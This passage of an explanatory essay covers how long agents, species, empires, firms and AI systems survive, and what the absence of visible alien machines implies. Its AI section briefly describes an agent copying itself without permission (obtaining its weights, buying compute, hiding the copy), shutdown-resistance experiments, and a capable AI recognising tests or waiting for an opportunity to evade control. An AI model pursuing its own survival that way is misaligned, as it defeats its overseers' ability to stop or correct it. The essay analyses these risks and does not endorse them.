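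Less extreme disagreements work the same way. In a reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers two estimates of humanity's extinction risk: 0.1% per year from the economist Nicholas Stern, and a figure at least ten times lower from Yew-Kwang Ng. Annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% give expected lifetimes of 1,000 and 10,000 years, which average 5,500 years if both risks are equally credible. A known risk of about 0.018% per year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same expected lifetime.

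An agent that reasons about its own survival will go through the same shift in belief. If 1,000 agents face the lower risk in the earlier example and another 1,000 face the higher one, about 990 of the first group and probably none of the second will remain after 10,000 years. A survivor can be more than 99.99% confident that it faces the lower risk, and it will almost certainly be right. The idealised agent described by Martin and colleagues uses the same kind of reasoning when it grows more confident of its safety with each danger it survives.

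That agent goes wrong because one of the possibilities it considers is a world with no risk. After surviving 10,000 years, it can hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in a million per year from no risk, since it would very probably have survived either way. But its chance of surviving the next million years is 37% with that risk and 100% without it. By the one-in-ten standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human history, an agent would need to survive for 2.3 million years before it could rule out a risk of 1 in a million per year.

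Survival is also evidence only about the way an agent has lived so far. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. However long it stays put, its survival gives it no reason to think that jumping is safe. An AI that had lasted thousands of years with five copies could conclude that five copies had kept it safe, but not that one would. If each copy still had a 10% risk per century, giving up the other four would cut the AI's average lifetime to about a thousand years.

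## Do more intelligent animals, institutions and AI systems last longer?

Biologists have compared death rates among animals with larger and smaller brains, and other researchers have measured how long states and firms last. There is no data yet on how long highly intelligent AI systems last.

Bird species with large brains for their body size have lower adult death rates, according to *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007), which covered 303 wild populations of 224 species. The study had to estimate brain size from close relatives for 40 of the species, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found that maximum lifespan also rises with relative brain size across 384 species.

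The usual explanation is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, according to which a large brain lets an animal respond flexibly to dangers that its instincts don't cover. For example, a bird that normally eats insects might learn to open seed pods during a cold spring. The studies fit this explanation but don't prove it, because brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence. Long life could also favor the evolution of large brains, since learning is more useful to an animal that will live long enough to use what it learns.

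### Larger brains and extinction

A species can die out even if its members are good at staying alive. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) examined 474 mammal species, measuring extinction risk by Red List category, from "least concern" to "critically endangered". They found no evidence that brain size directly raised or lowered the risk across mammals as a whole. Larger brains raised it indirectly, because mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and species that breed slowly are more likely to be in danger.

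One of their models scored each species on a continuous scale of risk. A species scored 0.49 higher for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of pregnancy length, and 0.51 higher for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of weaning age. For both traits, the 95% range of plausible effects was entirely above zero. For brain size, the range was −1.07 to 2.11, so brain size could directly raise or lower risk.

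Slow breeding is especially dangerous for animals that people hunt. Suppose a monkey population would grow by 5% a year if left alone, and hunters kill 10% of it each year. The population would halve in about 12 years. If larger brains helped the monkeys avoid hunters, so that hunters killed only 7% a year, it would still halve in about 29 years. A rabbit population that would otherwise grow by 15% a year would keep growing even if hunters killed 10% of it each year. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found the link with slow breeding among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. They found no significant link among 40 species threatened mainly by habitat loss, though 40 may be too few to reveal one.

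Among primates, the fate of individuals can differ greatly from the fate of their species. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) found that young primates survive better in species with larger brains, and that brain size mattered about twice as much as body size. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 94 primate species and found that those with larger brains were in more danger of extinction, even after allowing for slow breeding.

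Large brains seem to have helped more in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The living species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species of the same body size. Allowing for how closely the species were related reduced the difference to 14%, so much of the 83% difference reflects heavy losses in a few small-brained groups, such as the giant sloths.

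Body size was also a much better guide than brain size to which species died out. A model using body size and family relationships had an R² of 0.81, on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding brain size raised it only to 0.84, although the improvement was statistically clear.

UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports a similar result from the biologist Eric Abelson. Over the past 40 million years, most carnivores were considerably less likely to go extinct if they had larger brains, though brain size made little difference to the largest tenth of species. Abelson had earlier found the opposite among mammals alive today, and he thinks humans caused the change. The presence of humans can't be the whole explanation, because human hunters may also have caused many of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, when large brains apparently helped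 animals survive. But a monkey that could learn to avoid men with spears would find guns, roads and chainsaws much harder to avoid.

The mammals' main handicap, the slower reproduction that comes with intelligence, would only partly affect an AI. An AI can copy its software in minutes, but the machines it runs on take much longer to replace. If it lost them faster than it could build new ones, it would be in the same position as the monkeys. The animal studies also provide little evidence about an agent far more capable than humans, because every species in them was less capable than the humans who threatened it. They are more relevant to an AI with a rival as far ahead of it as humans are of monkeys.

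### The extinct human species

At least six human species lived during the Pleistocene, the age of glaciations that ended about 12,000 years ago, and all but one died out (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020, *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*). Just before they disappeared, three of them, *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals, lost a significant part of the range of climates they could live in. Raia and colleagues conclude that climate change was the main cause of these extinctions, and that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably made things worse for the Neanderthals.

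The Neanderthals had survived similar conditions before. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimated that the area with a climate that suited them was about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago as it was when they died out. One difference the last time was that *Homo sapiens* was moving into the region.

Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) groups the proposed causes into population effects, the environment, competition and interbreeding, and notes that several may have operated together. If interbreeding was the main cause, the Neanderthals did not entirely disappear, since a larger population absorbed them and many people still carry some of their DNA. Whether this counts as survival depends on what has to persist, the population or its DNA.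 The same question arises for an AI whose successor keeps only some of its goals.

The survival of *Homo sapiens* does not show that it survived because it was the most intelligent human species. If intelligence had made no difference and all six species had been equally likely to be the survivor, the most intelligent would still have survived one time in six. Whichever species survived would also be the one now trying to explain its success. And because nobody can give the extinct species an intelligence test, the claim that they were less intelligent rests partly on their extinction.

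Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of intelligence from those of population size, disease or luck, especially since the species were closely related and some met each other. They do show that a species can be much more intelligent than other animals and still go extinct. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut et al., 2025) describes the Neanderthals as the dominant human species in Europe for over 200,000 years. From that record alone, they could reasonably have expected to last much longer, but it contained little information about what would happen once a comparable rival arrived.

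### States and empires

An institution can outlast its members, so the lifetimes of states may be a better guide to how long an AI institution would last than the lifetimes of animals. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes roughly fitted a constant hazard rate, so an old empire would be as likely to end in a given year as a young one. At that rate, an empire has about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

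A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Its main database covers 324 states. A second database, with 291, gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The study disagrees with Arbesman's less than it seems to. Arbesman preferred a constant risk partly because it was the simplest description, but two more flexible ones fitted his 41 empires better. One of these, the gamma distribution, can describe a risk that rises and then levels off.

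States usually had more people, land and records after a century than at their founding, so the rising risk is surprising if knowledge and resources protect institutions. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) quotes one of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, who says droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside the society. For example, a full granary protects a state from a bad harvest if officials share out the grain, but the same harvest may start a revolt if a few families own the granary and raise their prices.

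The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States illustrate how resilience can decline. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize production fell and violence rose. Resilience reports that they recovered more slowly in each cycle than in the one before. They presumably knew at least as much about growing maize in 1145 as in 890, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the slower recovery.

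These figures need care because a state can "end" in very different ways. Scheffer and colleagues count both the arrival of a new ruling elite and a collapse in which government and written records disappear. Peasants might hardly notice a new elite, but the change could matter a great deal to an institution meant to preserve its founders' values. The end date can also be uncertain. Crusaders partitioned Constantinople in 1204 and the Ottoman Turks conquered it in 1453, so the lifetime of its empire depends on which event counts as the end.

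Nobody has measured the intelligence of these states, so the data can't show whether more intelligent ones lasted longer. The data do give some reason to doubt that an institution becomes safer as it grows older and richer. Whether that doubt extends to AI depends on why the states declined. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution staffed by loyal AI agents would have no succession crises or mutinies. If those were the main reasons that states fell, the historical hazard rates would be a poor guide to how long such an institution would last. If the main reason was complexity, an AI institution could fall for the same reason, since it would probably be far more complex than any ancient empire.

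### Firms

Firms are the closest existing parallel to a group of AI systems that compete for resources. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 26,561 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and counted a firm as dead when it stopped reporting sales. About half of the firms in a given group had died after ten years, and the risk of death was roughly the same at every age and in every sector.

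Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these firms' exits, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A competitor may buy a firm because its staff and products are good, so a firm's success can end its independence. Its factories and employees often carry on under the new owner, but its original aims may not. A capable AI could similarly disappear if a stronger one took over its hardware and kept only the parts it found useful.

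Resources did help, since firms that were larger when they entered the market tended to last longer. Experience is harder to assess. If some firms are sturdier than others, the weak ones should disappear early and the survivors' risk should fall with age, but Daepp and colleagues found that it stayed about the same. Individual firms may become more fragile as they age, which would cancel out the effect of losing the weak ones. Their paper discusses earlier research suggesting that older firms accumulate rules and become so specialised that a change in the market can ruin them.

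*On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) found that among 53 large British companies, the risk of dying rose with age, much as it does in adult humans. But all 53 had stopped trading by 1984. In any group chosen because every member has died, the risk has to reach 100% eventually, so a rise near the end partly reflects how the group was chosen. The much larger American sample includes firms that were still trading when the study ended.

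A constant hazard rate also fails to explain the oldest firms. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the risk were always about 10% per year, some 4,500 out of 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in AD 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006. At 10% per year, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 10⁶², so its risk must have been far below that of a typical listed firm for most of its history. An average over thousands of firms can therefore be very misleading about an unusual case, as a highly advanced AI would be.

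This evidence applies best to AI systems that have competitors. Better management doesn't make a firm safer if its competitors improve just as quickly, and the same is true of rival AIs. An institution without competitors wouldn't have this problem, but every firm in these data had competitors.

### AI systems

People currently decide how long an AI system runs. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 less than two years after releasing it, although nothing had damaged it. Faster progress in AI can shorten a system's working life by making it obsolete sooner. But progress may help a system's goals last longer if each model passes them on to its successor.

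Scores for what AI agents can do don't measure how long the agents last. METR, for example, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours might do an eight-hour task in twenty minutes and then stop. Failing the task wouldn't destroy the agent either, because somebody can start it again. By contrast, a program that can only record the temperature every hour could run for twenty years.

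Tests in which an agent runs a simulated business for months come closer to measuring survival, because a bad decision can bankrupt the business later. Small daily risks add up here too, though an agent can reduce them by noticing and correcting its mistakes. But the agent remains on its developer's servers even if the business goes bankrupt. A good result would suggest that an agent can manage the risks its testers thought of, over months rather than millennia.

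Self-replication is more directly relevant to survival, because an agent that could copy itself without permission would be harder to destroy. It would have to obtain its own weights, find and pay for computers to run them on, start the copy and keep it hidden. Failure at any step could stop it, and the steps may be harder in practice than in tests, because real computer owners check who is paying them and security staff look for intruders. A high score in a controlled test therefore shows that an agent has some of the abilities it needs, but is much weaker evidence that its copies would still be running a month later.

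Developers can also stop their own agents when they catch them misbehaving, by ending the programs and cutting off access to tools. In the experiments on shutdown, most of the resistance disappeared once the instructions were clear enough. This is good evidence that people can control present systems they are watching, and weaker evidence about any others. Suppose developers catch 100 misbehaving agents and stop every one. By the one-in-ten standard used earlier for human history, the chance of failing to stop an agent like these is probably below about 2.3%. But this calculation covers only agents that somebody noticed, and a more capable agent would probably be better at avoiding notice.

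Success at stopping today's agents therefore doesn't show that people could stop agents far more capable than humans, which might recognise a test, wait for a better opportunity or persuade somebody to help them. It would be equally wrong to assume that nobody could stop them. An AI that still depended on human industry would have to hide its use of chips and electricity as well as its intentions, or give its suppliers a reason to keep supplying it.

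## What does the absence of visible alien machines show?

Nobody has watched an advanced AI long enough to learn how long one lasts, but other civilisations may have built such machines long ago. If those machines usually survived and spread, some might be visible from Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were.

The absence of visible alien machines is puzzling because a civilisation could spread through the galaxy quickly by astronomical standards. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that this would take between 1 and 100 million years, while the galaxy's thin disk is about 10 billion years old. A civilisation that set out a billion years ago would have had time to do it at least ten times. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) also reports a survey of 100,000 other galaxies,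 which found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known account of what the silence implies. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through the universe. They include a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, complex cells and animals that use tools, and the last is expansion into space. No civilisation seems to have completed the last step anywhere we can see, so at least one step must be very improbable, a barrier Hanson calls the Great Filter.

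The filter has to be extremely strong. If each of the nine steps had a 1% chance, one star in 10¹⁸ would produce an expanding civilisation. Hanson counts about 10²¹ stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see, so there would still be about a thousand such civilisations.

Hanson expects expansion to be visible because it takes only a few willing colonists, even if everyone else prefers to stay home. The colonists would probably rearrange what they found, for example by surrounding a star with solar collectors, which would change its light.

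If the improbable step is in our past, the absence of visible alien machines is no reason to fear for the future. If the earlier steps were easy, something must stop almost every civilisation that reaches our stage from spreading visibly, but it need not destroy them. A machine that ran quietly beside its home star for a billion years would count as a failure in Hanson's scheme, even though it had survived.

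### Intelligence may be rare

Sandberg and colleagues argue that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. People who use the equation tend to enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew its exact value.

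Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because several factors were sometimes small at once.

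"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates that the uncertainty about the origin of life alone spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Taking that into account raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are included. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars make little difference, while the highest figure comes from the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

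They also work out which factor is most likely to explain the silence. The silence lowers their median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but their median for how long civilisations last by a factor of at most about two. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. That conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

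Life appeared fairly soon after Earth became habitable, but that doesn't mean it begins easily. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so he almost always fails. In the rare cases when he succeeds, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, we can only look back on a history in which every step needed to produce us succeeded, so a step that happened quickly may still have been extremely unlikely.

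### AI as the filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI ends civilisations before they can settle other planets. AI improves much faster than space travel, so Garrett expects every civilisation to face superintelligent AI while it still lives on only one planet. Rival groups may put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI may kill its makers with an engineered virus.

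Garrett infers that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. If the other terms in the Drake equation have optimistic values, one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, so only one or two would exist at any time. That could explain why radio astronomers have detected no alien signals.

If AI destroys the civilizations that build it, that doesn't explain why we see no alien machines. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) objects that such an AI could itself spread through space, and quotes Hanson's remark that it "should be visible". The more likely these AIs are to survive and expand, the worse they explain an empty sky. Garrett himself describes machines as especially well suited to space travel. AI can therefore explain the empty sky only if it also perishes or stays where it is.

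A nuclear war could destroy both the makers and the data centres that run their AI, as Garrett suggests. An AI might also kill its makers before it could survive without them. But to explain why we see no alien machines, such outcomes would have to happen almost every time. If one new civilisation arose per century for five billion years, there would have been 50 million civilisations. For even a 50% chance that none of them produced an expanding machine, each must have had less than about a 1 in 70 million chance of doing so. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to other theories of universal self-destruction, since a disaster that killed 99% of civilisations would still leave many for us to see.

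The filter doesn't need a single cause. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that it may lie "simply in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe". But small risks need time to add up. At a 20% risk per century, a civilisation would have to stay vulnerable for about 8,000 years before its chance of survival fell to 1 in 70 million. If machines can leave their home planet within a few centuries of their invention, ordinary dangers would not stop enough of them to explain why we see none.

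### Machines that stay unseen

Some machines might survive for a very long time without being noticed. Hanson concedes that small colonies in our asteroid belt could be hard to detect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that AI may destroy civilisations, but argues that an AI that developed self-running industry would probably send out at least some quiet probes or archives. It rejects a recent claim that a rational AI would have no reason to expand because expansion serves only human prestige. Whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goals, and an AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce its risk of destruction would have a reason to spread.

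*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that civilisations do not expand far because exponential growth is unsustainable. This is true of fast growth, but settling the galaxy doesn't require fast growth. A civilisation that doubled its number of settled stars every 100,000 years would reach 100 billion stars in under four million years.

Fear is another possible reason to stay quiet. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects any advanced aliens we meet to be AIs and considers the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. On this hypothesis, a civilisation can't be sure what strangers intend or how powerful they will become, so it hides, and may destroy any civilisation it finds. In one game-theoretic version, a civilisation that broadcasts gains nothing from a reply and loses everything in an attack, so silence is never the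 worse choice. The best choice could be different if contact were worth anything, or if striking first took a lot of resources or were likely to reveal the attacker.

Naudé also gives the opposite argument, that an AI that fails to settle its neighbourhood will lose the resources there to one that does. Both arguments assume that the AIs last long enough to compete. Like early death, hiding explains the silence only if it is nearly universal among civilisations.

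### Expanders that have not arrived

Fast-moving machines could be filling the universe without our seeing them. Suppose some set out from a point a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, the light from their departure reaches us after a billion years and the machines arrive after 1.11 billion, so astronomers would have only about 110 million years to notice them. If the machines travelled at 10% of the speed of light, astronomers would have nine billion years.

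Hanson, Martin and colleagues base a model on this effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. New civilisations like ours can arise only in space that nobody has taken. If grabby civilisations expand fast, they would already have reached most of the places from which we could see them, and we would not have arisen there to look. The same kind of observer bias hides past catastrophes.

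The main evidence for the model is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life has to pass several very improbable steps, the chance that a planet completes them rises steeply with time. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by arguing that expanding civilisations will soon have taken all the empty space, which sets a deadline for new ones to emerge.

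A critic can reply that planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues answer that only very strict limits on how long planets stay habitable would remove the puzzle. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would still put humanity among roughly the earliest 11% of civilisations. But that position isn't very surprising, so a reader who accepts such a limit has much less reason to accept the model.

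"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The grabby aliens model can't show that machines survive, because it defines a grabby civilisation as one that dies only if another displaces it. Hanson's 1998 paper gives some support for this assumption, since neighbours could resettle any colony that a disaster emptied, but risks that could destroy all the colonies together would remain.

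### Comparing the explanations

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind:

P(hypothesis given silence) = P(hypothesis) × P(silence given hypothesis) / P(silence)

The starting probabilities in this table are invented. The last row is included because it is the only possibility that the silence is strong evidence against.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
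|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is rare | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Machines arise often but die early | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Machines arise often and survive unseen | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Machines arise often, survive and are visible | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

The absence of visible alien machines nearly rules out visible survivors but leaves the other three possibilities in the same proportions as before, 2 to 1 to 1. Someone who first thought early death twice as likely as unseen survival would still think so.

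The absence of visible alien machines is still slight evidence against machines surviving. If they arise often, their chance of surviving falls from two in three to about one in two, because the absence rules out one of the ways to survive. If intelligence is rare, we learn nothing from the absence about how long machines last, since there were none to observe.

The three explanations would not predict silence equally well if some of them allowed exceptions. Suppose there have been 50 million machine civilisations, and each had a 1 in 50 million chance of escaping early death and becoming visible. The chance of seeing none of them is then only 37%, and the probability that early death is the right explanation ends up at 11% instead of 25%. Unseen survival would also become less probable as an explanation if a few of the survivors were conspicuous.

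Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a gloomier view by counting observers. They use the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible universes containing more observers in our position. If most civilisations expanded, they would quickly fill the space where others like us could appear, so the assumption favours universes where expansion is rare. Suppose we start out thinking that the chance of a civilisation at our stage going on to expand is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Their main calculation divides the probability of each value by the value itself, which makes the 1% figure about 98% likely.

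Even this doesn't separate early death from quiet survival, because Olson and Ord group together all failures to expand, including a decision to give up technology. It also depends on the self-indication assumption, which they think experience could test. The same reasoning favours a maximum expansion speed of 10% of the speed of light over one of 90% by 729 to 1, so evidence that much faster travel is practical would count against the assumption. The estimated chance of success would also rise again if humanity became able to expand.

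### What would change the answer

Microbes on Mars would count against the idea that intelligence is rare, provided that they originated separately from life on Earth. Suppose the chance of finding them were 10% if intelligence is rare and 50% otherwise. Starting from the probabilities that already account for the silence, the probability of rarity would fall from 50% to about 17%, and those of early death and unseen survival would rise to about 42% each. Hanson calls such evidence bad news because it makes a barrier ahead of us more likely. It would not show whether the barrier destroys machines or keeps them from spreading.

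Discovering another civilisation in our galaxy, living or dead, would tell us more. The middle estimates of Hanson and colleagues imply that we should expect even one to have existed there only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 becomes grabby. Ruins could then help show why so few do. If astronomers found several dead civilisations whose machines had all stopped within a few centuries of being invented, Garrett's proposal would look much stronger. Beacons that kept working after their builders died might be the easiest remains to find.

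Evidence for survival could come from distant civilisations or from a machine in our own solar system. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilisations may change their regions too subtly for us to have noticed. If so, astronomers might find long circular arcs where those regions end. A working probe in the asteroid belt would be more direct evidence. If the dust pits on its surface showed that it had been there for 100 million years, we would know that a machine can last that long, but not how many others had failed.
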